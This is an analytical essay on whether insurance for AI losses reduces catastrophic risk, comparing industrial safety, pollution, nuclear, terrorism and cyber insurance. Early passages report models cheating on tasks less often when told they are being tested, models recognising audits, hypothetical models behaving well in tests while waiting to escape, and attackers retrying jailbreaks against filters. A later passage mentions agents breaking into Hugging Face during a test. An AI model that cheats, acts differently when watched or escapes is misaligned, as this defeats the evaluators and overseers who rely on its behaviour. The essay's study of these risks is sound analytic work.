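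A small experiment on a newer model found a more worrying pattern. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that invited cheating, but only 7% of the time when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative. They may also be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than they first appear, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test.

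Anthropic's investigators found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of this figure, criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour had changed, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

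For routine losses, insurers can recover from this kind of mistake. An insurer that set its prices based on a 7% cheating rate in an audit would soon receive claims from customers whose agents cheated 34% of the time. It would lose some money, raise the premium and trust the audit less. But if a model behaves well in tests because it is waiting for a chance to escape, small claims will not correct the insurer's estimate.

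OpenAI's researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recent conversations with real users, removing personal details, and having a new model write the next reply. This should help catch any fault that comes up in everyday use, but conversations about recipes and spreadsheets probably give a model few chances to do catastrophic harm.

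### Attackers who can try again

A filter that works 99% of the time protects very well against routine misuse. If 10,000 users a year would otherwise get an answer that leads to a $1,000 claim, the filter cuts the yearly cost of claims from $10 million to $100,000.

Someone trying to build a weapon may need only one good answer. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A control that prevents 99% of an insurer's losses would therefore delay such an attacker by only a few days.

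Monitoring changes this a good deal. Suppose that each blocked attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. His chance of success before that happens is then about 17%. If he opens new accounts and uses four in total, his chance rises to about 52%, so the company also has to check who its users are. Fraud insurers have their own reasons to want such checks. This may be one of the better examples of controls for routine losses also reducing catastrophic risk, as long as the company watches for patterns of failed attempts and doesn't just count the answers that got through.

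The arithmetic treats every attempt as equally likely to work, but a jailbreak that works once will often work again, and an attacker can copy one from somebody else. He can also switch to a competitor's model with weaker filters, or run an open model on his own computer, where no insurer's conditions apply.

### More capable models

Insurers may also reward customers for choosing more capable models, because these tend to make fewer mistakes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. They combined standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models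 tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Fair decisions about loans, transplants and the like | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

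Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they examined mostly tracked capability. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. An insurance discount for a good TruthfulQA score would largely have rewarded using a bigger model, and bigger models contained more knowledge about biological weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve automatically with capability, so a developer had to work on it separately, and pressure from an insurer could have made more difference there.

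These models dated from 2024 and earlier and were much weaker than today's. The weapons test also measured only what a model knew, and a developer's safeguards may keep that knowledge from users. In later work, Domingues and colleagues measured capability and behaviour separately, and found that a loss of general ability explained little of the bad behaviour in their fine-tuned models.

A travel company that switches to a more capable model to lower its premium adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, because the model exists whether or not the company uses it. The incentive matters more for the developer. If an underwriter based a frontier developer's premium on its models' error rate, the premium could fall with each new model even if that model were more useful to someone making a weapon, unless the underwriter also checked that the safeguards had kept up.

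## Whether insurance draws safety effort away from catastrophe

A developer that wants an insurance discount for reducing false answers might hire people to do this, and its work on catastrophic risk could go on as before. But it might instead reassign people from the team that tests whether its models can help someone make a weapon. The insurer would then pay fewer claims while the chance of a catastrophe went up.

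Insurance might also lead companies to spend money on legal defence instead of safety, or help them sell AI faster than they can make it safe.

### Rewards for measurable work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She may work harder, but critics of such schemes feared that she would neglect to teach curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

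A simplified version of their model can describe an AI company. The company does x units of work on preventing routine losses and y units on preventing catastrophe. Each unit of routine work brings it a reward b, through lower premiums and more satisfied customers. Each unit of catastrophe work is worth v to it, for any reason at all, such as its founders' fears, its reputation or the law. The total cost of the work is

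½x² + ½y² + gxy

The squared terms make each extra unit of work cost more than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how doing one kind of work changes the cost of the other.

The company adds work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. For routine work this happens when x + gy = b, and for catastrophe work when y + gx = v. Solving the two equations together gives

y = (v − gb) / (1 − g²)

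A larger reward for preventing routine losses reduces work on catastrophe if g is positive and increases it if g is negative. The table sets v at 1 and uses an assumed reward of 0.5 from customers alone, which an insurer raises to 1.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Reward b | Routine work x | Catastrophe work y |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
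| They do not interact (g = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the two kinds of work compete, the insurer's reward increases the company's total safety work from 1 unit to 1.33, but society can still end up worse off. Suppose a unit of routine work is worth 1 to society and a unit of catastrophe work is worth 3. The reward then lowers the value of the company's work from 3 to 2.67 and raises its cost from 0.5 to 0.67, so the net benefit falls from 2.5 to 2. In this example, society loses whenever a unit of catastrophe work is worth more than 1.5 times a unit of routine work.

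In an AI company, g is positive when both kinds of work need the same staff and computing time. An engineer who spends a week reducing mistaken refunds can't spend that week studying whether a model hides its aims, and tests for the two compete for the same chips. g is negative when the two kinds of work share tools. To settle claims, a company may start recording every step its agents take, and those records may then make it easier to look for signs that an agent is trying to escape.

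Most companies probably have some of both. Logs and limits on agents lower g, while copyright filters and bias tests use up engineers' time and do almost nothing to prevent catastrophe. The balance also depends on how short of people and chips the company is, so the same insurance condition could help one developer and distract another.

### How strongly insurance pulls

If a company earns more because its products are more reliable, it can afford more of both kinds of work. In the model, if growth made all safety work a third cheaper, the company facing the larger reward would return to 1 unit of catastrophe work. But money may not be the main limit on this work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and a company with that much money could pay for far more safety research if it could find the researchers and spare the computing time.

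Holmstrom and Milgrom propose a different solution, which is that an employer give the tasks it can measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first worker does not distract the second. Frontier developers already do some of this. They have teams that work on dangerous capabilities and alignment, and these teams' budgets depend little on insurance. If such a team shared nothing with the rest of the company, g would be zero and the insurer's reward would not affect the team's work.

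The separation is never complete, because the teams still compete for chips and managers' attention. The company can also end it at any time. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which Trout describes as the company's only team dedicated to controlling future superhuman systems. Insurance had no known part in that decision.

Most policyholders put no effort into catastrophic risk, so insurance has none to divert. A travel company that deploys a booking agent has almost no motive to work on catastrophic risk and could do very little about it, so its y is zero both before and after it buys insurance. Diversion matters mainly at the few companies that train frontier models and at the firms that supply their safety tests.

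At those companies, the discount is too small to move many people to different work. Insurers have told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic risks might cost a frontier developer 6% to 10% of the limit. At 10%, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year, about a third of Anthropic's daily revenue. Even a discount of half the premium would hardly change what the company's engineers do. If the insurer raised b only from 0.5 to 0.51, catastrophe work in the example would fall from 1 to 0.993. Because the policies are so small, insurers also have little power to improve a frontier developer's safety.

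A discount is only part of the reward, however. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they have the right insurance. If large banks began to require a certificate such as AIUC-1 before buying from a developer, the certificate could be worth far more than the premium. The developer might then move a whole team onto passing the audit in time for a big contract.

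### Legal defence in place of safety

Insurers may be able to reduce payouts more cheaply through legal work than through safeguards. The company in the earlier hypothetical has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million routine loss. Suppose a $30,000 safeguard would halve that chance, saving the insurer $50,000 a year on average. A $10,000 legal review that halved the insurer's chance of having to pay after a loss would save the same amount and cost $20,000 less.

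Once the company has had the review, the safeguard would save the insurer only another $25,000, which is less than it costs, so it is no longer worth buying from the insurer's point of view. The victims suffer as many losses as before, and half of them get no compensation.

Talesh (2015), in *Legal Intermediaries*, studied how insurers advise customers in a field where this temptation is strong. Employment practices liability insurance pays when workers sue their employer for discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Talesh attended four national conferences on it over two years, held 29 short interviews there, and transcribed four online training sessions. He also read insurance policies, industry guides and the manuals insurers use to teach customers to prevent losses. Most of the 43 people in the industry he asked for formal recorded interviews refused.

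The speakers usually began by telling employers that the law was vague and that someone would probably sue them. One said, "I wouldn't let my daughter run a lemonade stand without EPLI", using the industry's abbreviation for the insurance. They then gave advice that often had more to do with lawsuits than with discrimination:

- Many employers give a struggling worker a written improvement plan, which sets goals and warns of the consequences of missing them. Speakers advised against these plans for workers whom the employer might dismiss, especially any who had complained, because jurors might see the plan as a trap.
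- In 2013 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases, which made employers liable for fewer people's conduct. Advisers suggested naming fewer supervisors, and keeping other staff out of training that might make them look like supervisors.
- When the subject was workplace bullying, one panel told employers not to worry, because the policy would cover it.

Insurers also found ways to cover punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. About 25 states forbid insurance for punitive damages or for intentional acts. Some policies get around this by applying the law of whichever state most favours coverage. Large employers can also buy a parallel policy in Bermuda, beyond state law.

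The same methods could weaken Weil's proposal for extra damages against AI developers. If an insurer in Bermuda paid those damages, they would affect the developer only through its premium. The premium could still make the developer more careful, but only if the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones.

Some of the advice that Talesh heard may well have reduced discrimination. Insurers gave employers free access to employment lawyers by telephone, reviewed their written policies, and supplied training on harassment. An employer who calls to ask whether she must accommodate a disabled worker and gets the right answer is more likely to obey the law. Talesh had no data on what employers did with the advice, so we can't tell from his study whether discrimination rose or fell. In *Employment Practices Liability Insurance and Ex Post Moral Hazard*, Meyers and Hersch (2021) argue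 that earlier critics misdiagnosed the main problem with this insurance, and find that the market mostly poses little or no threat to the law's goals.

Talesh's evidence is about what insurers encourage, and it applies most easily to AI when the same document both improves safety and helps a plaintiff. A company that records every blocked request for help with a pathogen can notice when one user keeps trying. But if that user succeeds and kills people, the records will show that the company had a warning. A lawyer who cared only about the trial might advise the company to keep fewer records. Memos in which researchers describe a danger they suspect but cannot prove create the same problem. Lawyers' control over what gets written down has already become an issue in responses to cyberattacks.

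Insurers already want good records of routine losses so they can settle claims. They could also ask for records of blocked requests and near misses, and promise not to raise premiums for honest reports. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the system American pilots use to report their own mistakes. Such reports could help both insurers and safety researchers, but a developer's lawyers would probably still object unless the law also kept the reports out of court.

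Trout adds that an insurer's incentives depend on the legal standard for liability. Under negligence law, a company is usually safe from liability if it takes as much care as the rest of its industry. An insurer can therefore limit its losses by bringing its worst customers up to the usual standard. It has less reason to pay for research that would raise the standard, because its other customers could become liable for failing to keep up. A sole insurer for the whole industry might even oppose higher standards. Customary practices can be very good in an industry that has had thousands of claims, but there is no good customary standard yet for detecting a model that hides its aims. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, partly because it leaves less to dispute in court.

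### Faster deployment

Some people want AI insurance mainly because it would help companies use more AI. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. Its example is Iran's oil exports, which plummeted after 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo.

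CSIS fears that AI could meet a milder version of the same obstacle. It cites a report that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. It wants federal policy to turn insurance from a "brake" on AI adoption into an "accelerator". China's government has the same aim. In March 2026 four of its agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. The guidelines name AI as a priority and set up pilot zones in three regions.

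Businesses presumably buy AI because it is useful, and selling more of it is not harmful in itself, but an ordinary premium covers only part of the risk. Suppose an AI agent would earn a small firm $200,000 a year but carries the same 2% chance of a $5 million loss. The loss would ruin the firm, so it does without the agent. An insurer then offers to take the risk for $120,000, made up of $100,000 for expected claims and $20,000 for overheads. The firm accepts and comes out $80,000 ahead.

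Society also gains, unless the agent adds more than $80,000 a year to the expected cost of catastrophe. For a $100 billion catastrophe, that is a 1 in 1.25 million increase in yearly probability, which is too small for anyone to measure. One more booking agent almost certainly adds much less, but the firm's fees also help pay for the next frontier model, which might add more.

That most policyholders are deployers is therefore less reassuring here than it was for staff and computing time. A deployer has no team working on catastrophic risk that insurance could distract, but thousands of deployers together provide much of a developer's revenue. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Investors fund research on that scale because they expect many more customers.

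More revenue would also pay for more safety research. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $6 billion on building more capable models and $200 million on preventing catastrophe. If its revenue doubles and the shares stay the same, it will spend $12 billion and $400 million. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether safety research is limited mainly by money or by time. The extra $200 million could buy many more tests of existing models. But it might not help much if researchers needed three more years to learn how to test for hidden aims and the extra $6 billion brought a dangerous model two years sooner.

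The role of insurance in this growth is easy to exaggerate. AI use grew very fast from 2023 to 2025, when hardly anyone sold policies that named AI losses. Many businesses may have felt protected by their older policies, though. CSIS cites AIUC's estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The new exclusions will be a better test, because if companies that lose their cover keep deploying agents at the same rate, a lack of insurance was never much of an obstacle.

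Even if exclusions slowed deployment, a frontier developer could keep using its newest models internally, which Anthropic considers the greater danger. Slower sales would only gradually reduce the money for training new models.

Advocates also argue that speed and safety can go together. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that "where AI governance is appropriately robust, growth and adoption are stronger and faster". According to CSIS, insurers reward good practices with lower premiums, the practices become cheap and standard, and more companies then feel able to use AI. This could well happen with hallucinations and data leaks. For catastrophic risk, insurers would have to tie lower premiums to measures that reduce that risk, and CSIS itself says that insurers cannot yet check which controls their customers have.

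Insurance could also slow deployment. Trout points out that insurers that can't judge how careful a company is can still charge it more for operating on a larger scale. He thinks competition is probably making developers release products too fast and too widely, so this charge would help. But a premium that covers only routine losses would discourage growth only in proportion to those losses.

### Evidence from AI companies

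There appears to be no public evidence that insurance has led any AI company to move staff, money or computing time to or from work on catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence that insurance doesn't divert safety effort, because most AI insurance policies are less than two years old and developers rarely publish how many people work on each kind of safety.

The evidence suggests that competition has a much larger effect than insurance. Trout argues that developers invest heavily in reducing hallucinations because the company that solved them would win customers, whereas preventing rare disasters brings no such advantage. He cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model.

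Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Among those shown a description of safety research that included bias and other everyday harms, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout concludes that experts consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. That is a reasonable reading, but the survey measured researchers' opinions, and changing the examples can shift answers for other reasons.

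Trout expects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. They believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first may decide humanity's future, and an insurance bill matters very little by comparison. The same beliefs help explain why frontier developers have teams working on catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that there was a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization.

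Anthropic's share filing contains both motives. Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. This work uses the same researchers and chips as work on misalignment, and probably takes far more of them than any insurer's audit does.

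An insurer could collect the missing evidence at little cost by asking a frontier developer, before selling it a policy and at each renewal, how many people and how much computing time it devotes to preventing catastrophe. If those figures fell in the year the company prepared for an audit of its chatbots, the insurer would have reason to ask why.

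## What other industries show about small losses and disasters

### Heinrich's triangle

AI insurance is too new to show whether preventing small losses also prevents disasters, but people in other industries have argued about this for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of every 330 similar accidents at work, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

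Suppose a factory has a loose floor plate that workers keep tripping over. Most stumble and carry on, a few bruise a knee, and eventually one falls into a machine. The cause is the same each time, and how badly someone is hurt depends on luck. A manager who fixes the plate after the third stumble also prevents the serious injury.

Insurers had a strong reason to follow this advice, because in the 1910s American states had made employers liable for injuries at work. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although better machinery also helped.

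Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his records have not survived. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed this out in 2011, and cited American insurance data in which the frequency of small claims had fallen much faster than that of large ones. If the ratio were fixed, both would have fallen at the same rate.

Later research supports a weaker version of the idea. In 2018 Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Establishments with a higher number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death, but whether the numbers formed a triangle depended on how the researchers graded severity. Linda Bellamy, who studied serious accidents at Dutch workplaces, concluded in 2015 that small accidents can reveal the causes of large ones if both involve the same hazard, so minor falls from ladders help to predict fatal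 falls but not explosions.

On that view, an insurer would learn almost nothing about catastrophic AI risk from a hundred copyright claims, but it could learn something from an agent that exceeded its permissions and deleted a test database, because another agent might exceed its permissions somewhere more dangerous.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that processed flammable liquid. They pumped the liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of an old vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

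The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent inquiry. BP paid for it, and former secretary of state James Baker led it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and similar injuries, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks.

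BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved greatly. But it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe too, according to the panel's statement in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

The refinery had plenty of relevant warnings. Investigators found at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from a vent stack between 1994 and 2004, and the liquid had risen unusually high in most of the tower's recent restarts. But a vapour release that hurts no one doesn't raise the injury rate. Heinrich's reasoning would have worked at Texas City if BP had applied it to vapour releases instead of minor injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board told BP to improve its incident reporting and find new ways to measure safety.

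On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That day the crew misread a pressure test on the well, which blew out and killed 11 people. Transocean later called 2010 the "best year in safety performance" in its history because its overall injury rate had been low, and it awarded its executives safety bonuses for the year.

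Neither accident shows what happens when an insurer has a lot to lose. In 1993, Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith described BP's policy of buying insurance mainly for small losses and bearing most large ones itself. Transocean had outside insurers, but its liability policies paid at most $750 million, about 1% of the at least $65 billion that the spill eventually cost BP. These insurers, like the AI insurers of 2026, had a much larger stake in routine claims than in disasters.

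A frontier developer could make BP's mistake with its chatbots. If customers reported fewer false answers every quarter, claims would fall, and the developer and its insurer might conclude that the company was getting safer. The equivalent of process safety measures would be how often agents access systems they shouldn't, how long staff take to notice, and how often someone runs a model without its usual safeguards. A developer could measure all of these today, but such incidents don't normally lead to claims.

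### Pollution

Insurance for underground fuel tanks shows more clearly what insurers themselves can do. Petrol stations store fuel in these tanks, and those made of bare steel rust until they leak. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, regardless of its age, and a fuel tax supplied most of the funds' money.

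By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had become insolvent. Illinois raised its tax to save its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the change, leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. The researchers estimate that Michigan avoided over 3,000 leaks in eight years, saving around $400 million at an average of $125,000 per cleanup.

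Prices explain much of the difference. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy, but over 30 years it would save its owner premiums worth more than $5,300 in present value. A past leak also raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would have made the insurance look more effective than it was. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because owners could be fined $11,000 a day for not reporting a suspected leak, state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and anyone buying a petrol station would normally test the soil first. AI insurers have much less protection against hidden incidents, because an agent that leaves its test environment leaves no physical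 evidence, like contaminated soil, for an inspector or buyer to find.

Trout cites this research as evidence that insurance makes companies safer when the risk is catastrophic, but it is weak evidence for that. A $125,000 cleanup is an ordinary claim, equal to only 0.25% of AIUC's $50 million limit. Yin and colleagues also compared private insurance with a flat-fee public fund. They show that owners are less careless when insurers charge according to risk, but they didn't test whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

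Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines do little to deter small firms, which can escape them by going bankrupt, and that firms ignore government rules on managing risk. Bankruptcy is less of a problem with insurance premiums because firms pay them in advance.

Environmental liability insurance seems to have made some companies in China less careful. Different places adopted it at different times, so *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) could compare firms before and after adoption with firms in places that had not yet adopted it. The paper found that firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution after the insurance was introduced. The effect was smaller in regions with strict supervision.

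The city of Shenzhen required electroplating and circuit-board companies to buy pollution insurance. *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, compared them with companies in other industries and in a neighbouring city. The requirement cut environmental violations by 0.48 a year per company, or 72%, although only about half of the companies obeyed it. Those that bought insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't.

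These figures imply that violations at the insured companies still fell from about 0.67 a year per company to 0.19. The uninsured companies improved too, perhaps because they expected insurers to charge them later for past violations. The prospect of a premium based on their record may have done more good than the insurance itself, which seems to have made its buyers a little careless.

Trout suggests, based on the pollution research, that insurance can make companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution but makes them more careful when the pollution could be catastrophic. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, including the country, the law and what the researchers measured. How strictly the companies are supervised may matter as much as the size of the loss.

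### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers working to prevent a catastrophe. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they could not find affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who would be liable for an accident, required insurance, and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required insurance.

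American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to police itself.

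The institute gets some of its power from insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join the institute and accept its inspections. When the managers of one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

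Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have become more than ten times rarer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. It is hard to say how much they deserve, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down, and a utility loses a lot of money whenever a reactor stands idle. Insurers' ratings show that they can recognize a badly run plant, but the ratings don't show whether surcharges have made any plant safer.

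Insurers had also covered American reactors for about two decades when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The industry founded its institute only after that accident.

Even in nuclear power, insurers risk only a limited amount. Trout notes that American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, adjusted for inflation. Like any insurer with a capped policy, it gains little from making a very bad accident less severe, but it still has a reason to prevent one.

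### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies without charging extra. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers had hardly reacted. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion.

Many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Banks often required terrorism insurance before they would lend, so large building projects stalled. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to pay most of the losses above a threshold.

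The Act brought insurers back, but it is much less clear that insurers have made attacks rarer. Specialists began to model terrorism for them, and Trout finds evidence that prices now vary at least by industry. Underwriters have little confidence in these models, though they prefer them to nothing. Barriers at one building may also just divert an attacker to the building next door. Insurers would have the same difficulty with AI misuse, since an attacker can switch to another AI model.

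Trout is more hopeful, concluding from the attacks that insurers price disasters reasonably well once they have thought of them. The COVID-19 pandemic gives this view some support. Life insurers had explicitly planned for a pandemic and came through it fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

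Insurers should therefore study possible AI catastrophes before one happens, and Trout recommends exercises in which they work through specific scenarios. But he expects insurers who recognize the danger to exclude it from coverage by default, as they did with terrorism.

### Schwarcz and Wolff on cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and the victims began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses and $170,000 to notify the victims.

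Many people hoped that cyber insurance would also make computers more secure. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for using them, and update their advice at each annual renewal, far faster than the government could change a regulation. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security called a meeting of experts to discuss how to expand the market. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it has done little to strengthen security.

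Cyber insurers struggled partly because they lacked data. Few laws required companies to report anything except breaches of personal information, so most didn't disclose other attacks. Attackers also changed their methods, which made old data misleading. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

AI incidents can be even harder to count. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

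Insurers also struggled to judge a customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether the company encrypted its data or required a second proof of identity at login. A company could truthfully answer yes to both and still have encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts protected only by a password. A proper technical inspection would catch this, but it costs money, and customers who don't want one can go to an insurer with a shorter form.

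Because insurers could not measure security well, they mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer pays $40,000 a year for a $10 million policy, then spends $8,000 a year on a safeguard that halves its chance of a $5 million breach, from 0.4% to 0.2%. The insurer's expected payout falls by $10,000, but the retailer's premium stays the same, so the safeguard mainly benefits the insurer.

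Insurers could have required the best safeguards instead, but they often did not know which safeguards were best, partly because of their own lawyers. After an attack, an insurer commonly supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use the document in court. So even an insurer with thousands of claims may not know whether the attacked companies had the safeguards it recommends.

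The last problem was the fear of correlated losses. Companies in every country and industry depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so one flaw in Windows could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold, keeping deductibles high and excluding some of the worst attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI, and in some ways to be worse, because there is even less agreement about which safeguards work and few insurers employ people who could audit a model. They make an exception for frequent, easily seen harms such as driverless car crashes. For most other harms, they want governments to require companies to report incidents and test their systems. Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting on expanding the market, and Schwarcz and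 Wolff blame the delay on the hope that insurers would collect the data.

### Trout's reply

Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, but he argues that they can still refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard, even if they can't work out the right discount for it. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could do it with defences against prompt injection.

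Trout also thinks the criticism of questionnaires is becoming outdated, because cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information. CSIS is more pessimistic, saying that cyber insurance needed about 20 years to mature and still never built the means to verify what customers tell it. Even a very good scanner would not help much with a frontier developer unless the developer let the insurer see how its staff use unreleased models.

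The two sides disagree most about how to interpret the industry's finances. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. The share paid out rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Schwarcz and Wolff take as a sign that insurers did not understand ransomware. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that the share later returned to its earlier level.

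Trout is probably right that cyber insurers can charge enough in total to cover their losses. But an insurer can do that without preventing any attacks, just by raising everyone's premium after a bad year. He also acknowledges that extensive exclusions of catastrophic attacks helped keep the business profitable. Profits therefore do little to answer Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that customers have not become much safer.

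Trout's stronger argument is that even crudely priced insurance restrains a company's activity, because a premium based on revenue rises as the company expands. This works in principle, but the effect on a frontier developer would be tiny at current coverage limits, because Anthropic might earn the equivalent of a year's premium in about eight hours.

Revenue is also a poor measure of dangerous activity at such a company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test and earned nothing, so a premium based on sales would not have risen if OpenAI had run ten times as many. An insurer could instead base the premium on computing power, which would count internal use, but safety research would then raise the premium as much as a reckless experiment that used the same amount of computing power.

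Conditions of cover look more promising for frontier developers, because an insurer can require a company to isolate its tests without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. But such conditions work only if somebody knows which safeguard to require, and nobody yet knows that for hidden aims in AI systems.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI

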